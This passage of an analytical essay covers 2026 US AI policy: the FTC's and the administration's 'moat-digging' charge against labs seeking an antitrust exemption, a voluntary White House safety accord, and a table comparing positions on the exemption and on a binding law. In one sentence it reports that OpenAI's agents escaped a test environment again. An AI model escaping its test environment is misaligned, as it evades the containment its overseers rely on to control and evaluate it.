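The Trump administration echoed the charge most clearly. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

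On September 29, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was still considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

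This arrangement let six large companies oversee themselves, which an administration that truly feared capture by the leading labs would have had good reason to avoid. The administration was also willing to restrict AI models. It had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June and, as Nolan notes, made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Sacks had also been accusing Anthropic of capture since 2025. The charge may therefore have been a convenient argument for a policy officials already preferred.

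Technical opinion is hard to find in the politics of the 2026 call. In 2024, members of Congress openly sided with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li against California's SB 1047. Ferguson, by contrast, objected to what the companies were asking for, and he didn't need a developer's support to do so. The employees' letter may have helped bring about the accord two months later, but the attack on Hugging Face may have helped too. On September 26, three days before the companies met at the White House, Fortune also reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment again.

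Some opponents of an exemption did not oppose a law, as the table shows. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports the position of the attorneys general.

| | Antitrust exemption | Binding safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wants a narrow waiver | Wants one |
| Trump administration | Called the request "moat-digging" | Chose a voluntary accord |
| Subscribers who sued | Don't mind the labs asking for one | Don't mind the labs asking for one |
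| 26 state attorneys general | Don't want to shield leading firms from competition | Want Congress to pass one |

The accusation seems to have weakened the case for the waiver more than the case for regulation. It may also have influenced Amodei, who moved from proposing coordination between companies in September to proposing a detailed law in November. But he had asked governments to impose part of his plan from the start, and he had publicly fought a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, so neither position was a response to the lawsuit. The election had also just made Congress more receptive. Whatever his reason, a law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same 90-day rule without agreeing on anything with one another.
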